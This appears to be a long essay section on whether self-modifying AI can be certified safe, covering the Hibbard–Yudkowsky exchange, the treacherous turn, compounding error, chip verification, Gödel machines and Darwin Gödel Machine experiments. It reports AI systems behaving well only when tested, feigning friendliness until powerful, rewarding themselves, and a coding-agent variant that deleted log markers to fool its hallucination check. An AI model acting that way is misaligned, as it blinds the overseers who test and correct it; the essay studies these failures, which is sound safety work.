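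The next day Hibbard (2006) withdrew the hard-wiring from his 2001 proposal. He had already replaced it in a 2004 paper with two learning processes that continue throughout the AI's life. The first learns to recognize people and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward. The second learns how to act, and its reward is the happiness that the first recognizes. He asked Yudkowsky to attack this stronger design and to say whether reinforcement learning had to fail at intelligence or at friendliness.

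On 12 June Yudkowsky (2006) replied that he meant friendliness. A superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley face from a human smile, since the images are different, but that doesn't mean it would classify them as the programmers want. He imagined an AI trained on 15 examples, with three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". It later meets 18 new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories.

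One rule marks only the two human smiles among the new examples as "plus", and another marks the smiley faces as well. Both rules classify the original 15 examples perfectly. Which rule is right depends on what the programmers wanted, and the new pictures don't contain that information. A more intelligent AI would apply its rule more accurately, but would have no more reason to use the rule its programmers had in mind.

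Hibbard (2006) answered on 15 June that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in the same way, and that they agree almost unanimously about what is human. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn this consensus, including that a molecular smiley face is not a person. He did not believe anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was "about as good as it gets". He also thought Yudkowsky's wish to prove that an AI would never violate certain invariants was hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, because effective learning tends to need something like genetic mutations or inspired, crazy ideas.

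Hibbard's revised design partly meets the objection. Human agreement would keep giving the AI information about what people want after its original training ended, including about things it had not encountered before. But the reward depends on signs of agreement, and Yudkowsky had already suggested that an AI able to build tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might prefer them to real people. Developers would not see this preference while the AI was too weak to build the speakers, so the change of context would be as dangerous as before.

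Yudkowsky argued that passing tests could not certify an AI, because a good design and a disastrous one might behave identically in every test their makers could run. Hibbard had asked him to show that every AI built on reinforcement learning must fail. Yudkowsky did not show this, but his narrower point about certification did not require it.

### An AI that recognizes a test

Unlike the AI discussed so far, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, a more capable AI might behave well because it is being tested. It has a reason to appear friendly until it is strong enough to prevent its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. People now usually call this separate reason to distrust tests the "treacherous turn", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, credits him with the idea in its entry *Treacherous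 Turn*.

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that unsafe AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", since an AI can't pursue its goals if it is destroyed. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog on LessWrong) traced the idea back to Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which an intelligent program fakes its own death, builds up its powers in secret and later turns on human beings. Ryan's novel is the earliest known source, but there may be earlier ones, because Muehlhauser described his timeline, which ends in 1993, as incomplete, and some early discussions took place on a mailing list with private archives.

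The Institute had not always worried about this. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that most fears of AI rebellion and betrayal came from imagining the AI as a resentful human. He advised against piling up safeguards for use against a hostile AI, because "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The 2010 argument does not depend on resentment, because hiding its goals would be useful to an AI with almost any goal that its makers would want to change. A passage that Econlib (2016) published in a debate on AI risk made a stronger claim, that an AI bent on making paperclips would show no sign of its real values until it was nearly certain of success.

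If an AI reliably recognizes tests, the untested conditions grow from a rare 1% to include every situation in which the AI believes nobody is testing it. More trials of the usual kind give no information about those situations.

Goertzel expected an AI with bad values to give itself away before it could deceive people well. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. His argument is more persuasive for an AI that has to invent a false personality and keep it up in long conversations than for one that only has to behave differently when it detects a test.

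Even an unintelligent program can behave differently when tested. Muehlhauser, who reserves the term "treacherous turn" for systems that learn to detect tests and hide unwanted behavior during them, found an example in research published in 2001. He cites an account by Charles Ofria, who worked with small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Eventually, mutants appeared that stopped copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. They had no plan, and removing every program that failed the test had been enough to produce them. Ofria found out because he could also see how fast the programs copied themselves outside the test. Goertzel could fairly count this as an early deception that its makers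 caught.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported in September 2025 that further training had made a model more likely to recognize a situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They also found that this awareness made models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. A low rate of bad behavior in such a test may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing that it is being tested.

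This falls well short of a treacherous turn, which would require a model to hide a lasting goal until it could no longer be stopped. Apollo and OpenAI also detected the awareness and measured its effect, as Goertzel would have expected at an early stage. But their result undermines the rule of three's assumption that a model's behavior in tests is a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere.

### Whether gradual progress would make tests enough

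Many critics reject the premise that the change may be sudden. Robin Hanson disputed it at length in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). If AIs improve in small steps, their makers can test them at every level of ability, and each new version will meet only a few situations that the last one did not. When something goes wrong, the AI will still be weak enough to correct, and its makers will learn something about how such systems fail before they build the next one.

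Fermi's experiment gives this objection some support. To bring the pile to criticality, he had the last control rod pulled out a little at a time. He watched the radiation rise and level off after each step, and kept an emergency rod ready, which at one point shut the pile down automatically. But he also had a theory that let him tell his colleagues where the pen on the graph would level off and, at the last step, that it would keep climbing. Without the theory, they would have had reason to expect the next reading to level off like all the earlier ones.

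Tests can also be useful without any such theory. Suppose a company tests a new model before release, finds that it sometimes goes beyond the limits its operators have set, and shelves it. The company has caught a serious fault in time, as supporters of gradual testing would hope. It would be absurd to give up such tests just because they can't prove a system safe.

The example also shows that failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. One clear failure is enough to show that a model is unsafe in some conditions. A pass would have shown the company only that the model stayed within its limits under the test conditions, and the model might have behaved better because it recognized the tests.

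Gradual progress would weaken Yudkowsky's argument considerably, because his fifth premise would be false and the AI's makers would find many faults in time to correct them. The other four premises could still be true. Even if each step is small, some version of the AI will be the first that can successfully resist correction, and its makers will have to decide whether to run it based on evidence from earlier versions that could not. A small gain in general ability may also greatly change what an AI can do, for example when it first becomes able to recognize most tests or to copy itself to computers that its makers don't control. Repeated testing may even make the first version that can resist correction harder to judge. Correcting every visible fault and keeping the versions that pass will remove many real faults, but it will also favor any version whose faults appear only outside the tests,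 as Ofria did with his self-copying programs.

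## How errors add up over many self-modifications, and what machine-checked proof changes

A check that is almost always right may be good enough for an AI that rewrites itself once, but Yudkowsky expected an AI to rewrite itself so often that even very rare errors would add up to near-certain failure. Suppose that each rewrite has the same small chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, independently of the others. The goals then survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*np*), so their survival depends on the number of rewrites multiplied by the risk of each.

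Yudkowsky used a billion rewrites as his illustration, though nobody knows how many a real AI would make. With that number, the chances are as follows:

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Chance that the goals survive a billion rewrites |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 | about e^-1000, or 1 in 2 × 10^434 |
| 10^-9 | 37% |
| 10^-10 | 90% |
| 10^-11 | 99% |

An error rate of one in a million, excellent in most human work, leaves practically no hope here. To keep the total risk under 1%, *p* has to be about 10^-11, or one in a hundred billion. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, covering only the tested conditions.

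Yudkowsky made this argument in a LessWrong comment before the Institute changed its name. He was answering people who would settle for a "heuristic" design with perhaps a 40% chance of working. He thought they would never study such a design closely enough to find a small risk that recurred with every rewrite, and so would not learn that its real chance of working was close to zero. In 2013 he again described the aim as a billion successive self-modifications, each with no significant independent chance of critical failure. He did not claim that proof would make an AI perfectly safe, and *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, from the same year, denies that proof is about "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

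### Failures that all the rewrites share

Suppose instead that the AI accepts a rewrite only when a checking program has approved a proof that the new code preserves the AI's goals. An approved proof can still have a false conclusion if an axiom is false or the checker has a bug. Let *q* be the probability that such a flaw exists. If there is no flaw, every approved rewrite is sound, so the total risk from this source is at most *q*, however many rewrites the AI makes. The risk is about *q* if the AI makes enough rewrites to run into any flaw there is.

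The next table compares an independent risk of one in a million per rewrite with a shared risk of 1%, which is ten thousand times as large:

| Number of rewrites | Total risk if independent (10^-6 each) | Total risk if shared (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | at most 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | at most 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | at most 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | at most 1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically 100% | at most 1% |

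With these figures, an AI that needed only a thousand rewrites might do better without proof. The argument for proof is strong only if the number of rewrites is very large.

Cryptography offers a real example of a shared risk. MIRI recounts that in 1979 Michael Rabin proved that no attacker could break his encryption system without being able to factor a certain large number, which is very hard as far as anyone knows. A billion messages sent with this system share a single mathematical risk, because if anybody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, all the messages become readable at once. The theorem covers only the kind of attack it describes. An attacker who can get the owner of the key to decrypt messages of the attacker's choice can work out the factors without any new mathematics.

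We shouldn't assume that *q* is tiny. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the essayist Gwern argues that proofs have been unreliable in practice, which limits how confident anyone can be in a conclusion that rests on one. Mechanical checking removes most errors of derivation, but it can't show that the axioms are right. Yudkowsky wrote in the tiling-agents post that proofs have no significant failure rate per step "if their axioms are semantically true", meaning true of the actual program and the machine that runs it.

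### How engineers prove a chip design correct

In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that a formal proof of ten billion steps is "just as reliable" as one of ten. That doesn't hold when people check the proof by eye. A reader who misjudges one line in 10,000 has a 99.9% chance of checking ten lines without a mistake, but would make about a million mistakes in ten billion lines. A machine verifier applies the same short program to every line, so a bug in that program is one risk common to all the lines, not a new risk at each one. Hardware faults are a separate risk at each step, but that risk is very small, and a second run on another computer would catch nearly all of them.

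Yudkowsky's example was a chip with 155 million transistors. Engineers and computers divide the work of proving such a design correct:

1. A human engineer chooses the next lemma, one that looks both useful and within reach.
2. A complex program, the theorem prover, searches for a formal derivation of that lemma from the axioms and the lemmas already proved.
3. A simple program, the verifier, checks every step of the derivation. If it passes, the engineer chooses another lemma, until the last one is the claim about the chip.

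A human engineer helps the prover because the search grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If ten moves are possible at each step and the proof takes 20 steps, a blind search may have to try 10^20 sequences. If the engineer supplies the correct halfway point, the prover needs two searches of at most 10^10 sequences each, which is five billion times less work.

Only the verifier has to be trustworthy. A badly chosen lemma wastes time, and a bug in the prover leads to a derivation that the verifier rejects. An AI that rewrote itself would also do the engineer's part. Separating invention from checking partly answers Hibbard's worry that effective learning needs mutations and crazy ideas. The AI could get ideas for rewrites from any source, because it would adopt only those that came with a valid proof. It would also have to give up good ideas it could not find a proof for.

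The separation between suggesting and verifying depends on logic being monotonic, which means that new information never invalidates a valid proof. Evidence isn't monotonic, because one fact may make a rewrite look 99% safe and another may then make it look dangerous, so a suggester that omits facts can mislead a verifier that accepts probable arguments. In the discussion under the tiling-agents post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the separation therefore fails for agents that reason with probabilities.

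### The Pentium fault and what chip makers did next

In November 1994 Intel admitted that its Pentium processor, used in millions of computers, produced inaccurate results because of a fault in the circuit that divides floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent values with fractional parts. In January 1995 Intel took a $475 million charge to cover the cost. *Machines Reasoning About Machines* (Moore 2015) describes what followed at several other chip makers. J Strother Moore, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped develop the theorem prover ACL2, so he was reporting on the success of his own tool.

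Intel's competitor AMD was then designing a processor called the K5. In 1995, before AMD manufactured the chip, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann proved that its division algorithm was correct. Moore calculated that testing every possible case would have taken about 8 × 10^24 years on Tianhe-2, a supercomputer of the 2010s.

The algorithm shows how a proof can cover so many cases. To divide by a number *d*, the chip first looks up a rough value *s* for 1/*d* in a table. It then twice replaces *s* with *s*(2 − *sd*). If *s* is too small by a fraction *e*, then *sd* equals 1 − *e*, and the new value times *d* is (1 − *e*)(1 + *e*), or 1 − *e*². An error of one part in 256 becomes one in about 65,000, then one in about 4 billion, apart from rounding. This algebra holds for every *d*, so nobody has to test each value.

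The rounding needed much more work, and the complete proof took 1,200 lemmas. It shows that dividing any number in the chip's format by any nonzero number in that format gives the exact quotient, correctly rounded.

AMD later built a program that translated its chip designs into the language of ACL2. To check the translation, AMD compared the translated model with its own emulator on hundreds of millions of floating-point tests. The proof had to assume that the model matched the design, and these tests supported that assumption. ACL2 users then verified all the elementary floating-point operations of AMD's Athlon and Opteron processors. Proofs of division and square root for IBM's Power4 followed.

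Centaur, a smaller processor designer, used hundreds of machines to repeat all the proofs for its current design every night, so that engineers could deal with an error the day after introducing it. According to Moore, the staff who did this work cost less than the license fees Centaur had previously paid for regression testing, which repeats old tests after each change. One bug they found would have caused only four failures among 2^160 (about 10^48) possible tests, so random testing would never have found it.

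These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that machine-checked reasoning stays reliable over very many steps. Moore also lists work on a signal processor, microcode and an operating-system kernel, but no proof of a whole 155-million-transistor chip like the one Yudkowsky described. Moore says hardware companies are more open to formal methods because their specifications are clearer, their designers are committed to them, and bugs in a finished chip are expensive. Software often lacks such clear specifications, though researchers have proved some complete programs correct, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

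ACL2 is itself a large program, so Moore also asks how anyone knows that it is sound. His answer is Milawa, a prover that Jared Davis built in 11 levels, the lowest of which is a primitive proof checker. Each new level is more powerful in practice than the one below. Before using a new level, the system checks a proof that it accepts only what the primitive checker could have accepted, given a long enough derivation. The system then no longer has to write out those long derivations, and the soundness of all ten higher levels depends on the small primitive checker.

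Milawa is a real, though modest, system that resembles the chain of provably correct rewrites Yudkowsky imagined. But Davis designed its levels in advance, and they preserve the validity of proofs rather than a goal about the world. An AI also has to believe that what its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem makes that belief hard to justify.

### Whether the failures would be independent

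The figure of e^-1000 assumes that failures are independent across rewrites, which is doubtful because a flaw in how an AI judges its own rewrites is either present from the start or absent throughout. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the design has a flaw that corrupts the goals once in a million rewrites, and that otherwise it has no such flaw. The average risk per rewrite is then 5 × 10^-7, and compounding that average over a billion rewrites would give a survival chance of e^-500. The true chance is about 50%, because the flawless design survives and the flawed one almost certainly doesn't.

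Yudkowsky allowed for this by writing of failures that are "conditionally independent", meaning that each rewrite still carries its own risk once the facts about the design are settled. If a design has such a risk, a billion rewrites will probably be fatal. The calculation doesn't rule out a safe unproved design, but it shows that the makers of one need a good reason to believe that the recurring risk is practically zero. A successful start gives them little evidence of this, because ten good rewrites make a large flaw less likely but are almost no evidence against one that acts once in a million rewrites.

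If each rewrite has at most a 10^-11 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a billion rewrites is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are independent. This is because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

Probability theory, like logic, can be used to prevent small risks from adding up. One critic in the 2013 discussions proposed using a martingale. Let *X* measure the quality of an AI on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose the AI makes a change only if the expected value of *X* afterwards is at least as high as its current value. The average of *X* over all possible histories then never falls below its starting value. Since *X* is never more than 1, that average can't exceed the share of histories in which *X* is still above 0. An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least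 a 99% chance of never reaching catastrophe, even if every step is partly random.

The mathematics is correct, but nobody in the discussion could say what *X* would measure or how an AI would calculate it. Yudkowsky asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, since he expected every change of context to invalidate guarantees based on tests. He said he would accept statistical methods that gave a failure rate of 10^-100 per rewrite if their assumptions were true. So part of his case for proof was that he knew of no other method with a failure rate that low.

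### Whether an AI would become more careful

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same, although an AI that grows more competent should make fewer mistakes. Another participant in the discussions pointed out that if the risks of successive rewrites are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2% however many rewrites follow. The total is about 1.1%.

The total risk therefore depends heavily on how fast the risk per rewrite falls. If the *k*th rewrite has a risk of 1% divided by *k*, the chance of at least one failure in a billion rewrites is about 19%, and it continues to rise slowly towards certainty. If the risk is 1% divided by *k*², that chance never exceeds about 1.6%. A lasting chance of survival remains whenever the individual risks have a finite sum and no single rewrite is certain to fail.

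There is some reason to expect such a fall. Like Gandhi with his pill, an AI that still has its original goals wants to keep them, and as its abilities grow it can put more effort into checking each change. It can also make fewer changes. At a risk of one in a million each, it could make about 10,000 rewrites before the total risk reached 1%. A defender of MIRI's research imagined a person, copied into a computer, who tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to their own mind. He expected that someone relying on ordinary careful reasoning would either lose their values or decide against most of the changes.

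But nobody has measured how *p* would fall, and greater competence helps only while the goals are intact. Once the goals were corrupted, the AI would use its better judgment to protect them. The early rewrites are the most dangerous in this picture, because the AI is least able to foresee their effects. This fits the limited role Yudkowsky gave to proof in the tiling-agents post, where he recommended something like mathematical reasoning for "certain particular types of self-modification during some developmental stages".

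### Copies, votes and error correction

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts by using several copies. Suppose three copies of an AI vote on each rewrite, the majority decides, and each copy independently has a 10^-6 chance of wrongly approving a harmful rewrite. The chance that at least two approve it is about 3 × 10^-12. Over a billion rewrites, the total risk is about 0.3%, well within the 1% limit, without any proof.

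Copies of the same program, however, tend to make the same mistakes. If only 1% of the errors are common to all three, the risk per rewrite is about 10^-8, and the chance of surviving a billion rewrites falls to about 1 in 22,000. Voting protects well against a flipped bit, which is unlikely to strike two copies in the same place, but much less well against a misunderstanding that all the copies share. Differently designed judges would help, but their makers would have to show that the judges had fewer than about one error in 100,000 in common.

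Error-correcting codes have a similar limit. They can preserve a stored goal through any realistic number of copies, since the AI can use redundant data to correct errors. But the goal's effect also depends on the code that interprets it. If a rewrite changes how the AI recognizes human beings, the stored goal may be intact and still lead to different actions.

Some critics hoped that later versions of the AI would repair the mistakes of earlier ones, which is plausible for mistakes that make the AI less effective. An AI with almost any goal would have reason to fix a slow planning routine, for example, because it causes delays. But the AI has no such reason to fix a changed goal, because it judges the results by the new goal. If the fault is in the code that decides what counts as a fault, the AI may even change the healthy parts to match it. People or other systems could still correct the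 AI while they kept an independent record of the original goal and had the power to enforce it, but Yudkowsky did not want a design to depend on that power.

### The inside of a chip and the outside world

A proof about a chip can be so reliable because engineers build the chip to behave like a logical formula. A voltage in the chip can take many values, but each circuit uses energy to push the voltage back towards one of two levels, which stand for 0 and 1. Small disturbances disappear at the next circuit instead of accumulating, so a model with only zeros and ones is almost exactly right. In the tiling-agents post, Yudkowsky called these two levels "thermodynamically expensive crisp variable states" and wrote that first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, fits most real environments poorly.

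The world outside the chip has no such circuits to keep it orderly. A proof that a robot will never injure anyone would need axioms about floors, weather and people, and each would probably be false in some situation. All ten billion steps of the proof could be valid and the robot could still hurt somebody on a wet floor. An AI has to estimate probabilities for such things and revise them. Rewriting its own code is different because, at least at first, the change happens entirely inside the chip.

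This advantage applies to the hardware and doesn't automatically extend to the AI's goals. Even if a chip carries out every instruction exactly as specified, nobody may know how to state the AI's goal in terms of those instructions. The K5 proof could start from an exact definition of division, but a proof of goal stability needs an equally exact definition of the goal and of what it means for new code to keep it. The hardware advantage may also be temporary, because an AI that designs new processors or builds machines to carry on its work must rely on physical assumptions that inspecting its current code can't confirm.

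## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

Yudkowsky described what a self-rewriting AI should prove, but not how to build one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already worked out a theoretical design in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). His program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Yudkowsky cited the design as a related notion in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas whose meaning is that they cannot be proved.

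### The parts of the machine

The machine is a computer with a lifetime of *T* time steps. It receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and sends outputs that may affect its surroundings. In the standard version, its utility at any moment is the expected sum of all rewards from then until step *T*. Its designers can substitute any other goal they can write as a formula.

The initial software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the environment, and can be any existing learning method, however poor. A proof searcher looks for better software, starting from axioms about:

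- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next
- the environment, including what the designers know about how inputs depend on earlier outputs, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions
- the utility function, including the rewards and the costs of computing and acting
- the initial software itself, including the proof searcher.

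The last item requires the code to contain a description of itself. This is possible, though it looks circular, because a program can print its own text, as Schmidhuber points out.

The searcher tries programs that write proofs and gives more time to those with a higher prior probability, usually the shorter ones. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the current contents of part of the machine's memory, so they can't insert an invalid step. Recording the memory is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does.

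Along with each proof, the searcher writes a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. It is looking for a proof of the "target theorem", which compares two choices at some future time *t*₁:

utility of switching to the candidate at *t*₁ > utility of continuing with the present program at *t*₁

When the searcher finds such a proof, a short routine checks that *t*₁ has not passed, changes a single bit from 0 to 1, waits for *t*₁ and transfers control to the candidate. The candidate can then overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

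### What "globally optimal" means

Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so its utility includes that of any better rewrite the search would find later. The machine should therefore turn down a small improvement now if waiting would bring a much larger one soon. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, making a switch the machine has proved useful has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

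The theorem compares the switch only with what this searcher would find, not with every possible program. If the searcher is slow, waiting for a better rewrite gains little, so a modest rewrite can count as globally optimal. Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also too weak for a real machine, because consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly.

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later rewrites, because the utility of switching includes everything that follows from it. But if the proof depends on those later rewrites being good, the machine has to trust proofs it has not yet found, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that.

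### A toy rewrite from proposal to switch

One of Schmidhuber's examples is an environment in which the best strategy is to press a lever over and over. Suppose, to put numbers to it, that the machine has a lifetime of 1,000,000 steps. Its axioms state that each press earns a reward of 1, that it can press at most once per step, and that nothing else earns anything. Its initial problem solver has a long set-up phase and will not touch the lever before step 600,000. A rewrite could then go as follows:

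1. The searcher writes a candidate that replaces all the software with a loop that presses the lever at every step. Installing the loop takes 10 steps.
2. It calculates the value of switching at step 50,000. The presses would begin at step 50,011 and earn 949,990 in total.
3. It calculates a limit on the value of continuing. The machine can prove from its own code that no other candidate could take control for at least another 100 steps. Since no program can press more than once per step, continuing earns at most 949,900.
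4. The first figure is larger, which proves the target theorem. If the searcher completes the proof by step 49,000, the checking routine sets the bit, waits until step 50,000 and starts the candidate.

The limit on rewards makes this proof easy, because the machine can rule out every later alternative without identifying any of them. Few real environments have such a limit. The rewrite also deletes the proof searcher, so the machine will never improve again. Schmidhuber accepts this, noting that in some uninteresting environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb".

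### What the design does not supply

The machine evaluates every rewrite by the utility function its designers gave it. It can replace that function, but only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one. Like Gandhi refusing the pill, it protects its current goal, whether good or bad. If its reward is an input signal and it finds a way to send itself that signal, it may be able to prove that doing so is useful. Yudkowsky's green button example describes the same failure.

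The proof search is also far too slow to use. Schmidhuber shows that his searcher is as fast as the best proof-writing program *w*, up to a constant factor of about 1/*P*(*w*), where *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of that program. If *w* has 25 instructions drawn from a set of 16, this factor is 16^25, or about 10^30. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 40,000 years for every step that *w* takes. The machine can in principle rewrite its searcher to remove this delay, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher. Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems the designers should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

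The machine ignores any useful rewrite that it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. Schmidhuber replies that without a proof "humans cannot do much either", which is unconvincing, since people often adopt a better method on good evidence alone. His better answer, given elsewhere, is that the proofs can be about expected utility, so the machine might prove that an experiment is worth doing and then that, given the result, a rewrite is probably an improvement. But the machine would need a probability model of how the rewrite affects everything it does afterwards.

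### Why Yudkowsky called the criterion underspecified

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky rejected three rules that an AI with limited computing power might use to choose its rewrites. He wrote that maximizing is impossible and that satisficing, or accepting anything good enough, is too weak. He called the third rule, Schmidhuber's "swapping criterion", "underspecified" without elaborating.

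One plausible reason is that the value of continuing the search depends on what the searcher will find later. Suppose switching to a candidate is worth 101, while continuing is worth 100 if nothing better turns up but 200 if a much better candidate appears soon. The machine's code and inputs already determine whether it will appear, but the machine may be able to find out only by continuing the search. Schmidhuber's axioms include probabilities for the environment, but he does not explain how the machine should assign probabilities to the results of its own unfinished calculations. Without those probabilities, the machine may be unable to prove that either choice is better. It would then keep its old program by default, even if switching was the sensible choice.

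### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent rewrites its own Python code, such as its editing tools and workflow, but not the language model.

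The system keeps an archive that begins with a single agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the modified copy as a new agent on a few programming tasks, and on more if it does well. It adds the new agent to the archive if the code runs and the agent can still edit software.

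A new agent can enter the archive without scoring higher than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, scored lower than their parents. The tests therefore influence which agents have descendants, but they don't certify each change as an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages:

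| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks used in the run) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot (full) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agent gained 24 percentage points on the Polyglot tasks used to select it, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some of this difference is probably due to selection, since the agent with the highest score on 50 tasks is likely to have been partly lucky. But much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later self-improving agent that scored higher, solving 78.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset, but it used a different language model, so the figures don't show which method is better.

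### A variant that cheated

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agent. When its input became very long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its results, then reported that all the tests had passed. The agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If the model copied these markers into its own text, a checking function counted this as a hallucination. The researchers hid this function from the agents because they had found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it.

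One variant reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as removing imaginary tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checking function then had nothing to detect, even though the problem remained unsolved.

Requiring a proof might not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine had used the same score as its utility function, it could have proved that removing the markers would raise its utility.

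The experiment also illustrates Yudkowsky's warning, in his 2013 post, that statistical tests, such as an evolutionary algorithm's average score on a set of problems, were unsuitable for rewrites that could cause catastrophic failure, for instance by affecting how an AI represents its goals. The variant's rewrite caused no such failure, but it disabled the means of measuring whether the agent was doing what its makers wanted.

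### Statistical guarantees in place of proof

In several later systems, researchers try to recover some of the assurance lost in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires each candidate to pass a statistical test on fresh data. The designers choose a limit δ, such as 5%, on the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. The *k*th test can have at most a δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)) probability of accepting such a change. These probabilities add up to no more than δ, however many tests there are.

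This directly addresses the problem of compounding risk, and the number of trials needed per test rises surprisingly slowly. By their formula, with δ at 5%, about 240,000 paired trials are enough to give a real improvement of one percentage point a 90% chance of acceptance in the first test, and about 1.3 million are enough in the billionth.

But the guarantee covers only the average score on a fixed kind of task. A change that raises the average by one point but causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses is an improvement by this measure, so the test should accept it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. Ruling out such rare failures by testing would still take the enormous number of trials required by the rule of three.

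Their experiments also had mixed results. In one simulation, a system that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate accepted none in 2,000 runs, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary significance test at each step did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In other simulations, the gate made fewer errors than the ordinary test, but it also rejected more useful changes and ended with lower scores.

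Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, chose a weaker guarantee to avoid losing so many useful changes. They limit the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, instead of the chance of accepting any harmful change. When the system accepted every change with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes made the agent worse. Their method reduced this to 2.78%. That is a good result for a coding or question-answering agent that its operators can repair, but not for an AI whose first serious mistake might be fatal. With a 5% limit, a thousand accepted changes could include about 50 harmful ones.

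*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a self-improvement scheme as equivalent to the Gödel machine, with the same optimality guarantee, but the designers still have to supply the axioms and the utility function. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the inventors of the Huxley-Gödel Machine proved that a system could simulate a Gödel machine if it were given the future performance of each agent's whole line of descendants. A real system can only estimate this from the descendants it has already tested.

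### What a proof would have to cover

The Gödel machine can rewrite the searcher that judges its rewrites. Wu and colleagues avoid the resulting problem of self-trust by putting the tests, the data and the error budget in a protected layer that the system can't change. The cheating variant shows how carefully designers have to choose what to protect, because the agent could reach the log that the checking function depended on, though not the function itself. Some newer systems protect less. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

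The success of the Darwin Gödel Machine is strong evidence against requiring a proof that every rewrite is beneficial. It found many useful changes that nobody knows how to prove useful, and a Gödel machine with the same knowledge would have rejected them. But Yudkowsky did not require proof of benefit, since he would also accept rewrites that were only "provably noncatastrophic".

For the cheating variant, the corresponding condition would have been that every new version still records each real tool use with the required marker. This condition is precise and concerns a small piece of code, and it is much easier to prove than the claim that a new editing tool will help a language model. A simple rule against editing the logging code would have had the same effect. An AI's goals are much harder to protect this way, because nobody has yet specified them as exactly as a log's format.

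## Löb's theorem: why a proof-based agent cannot simply trust its successor

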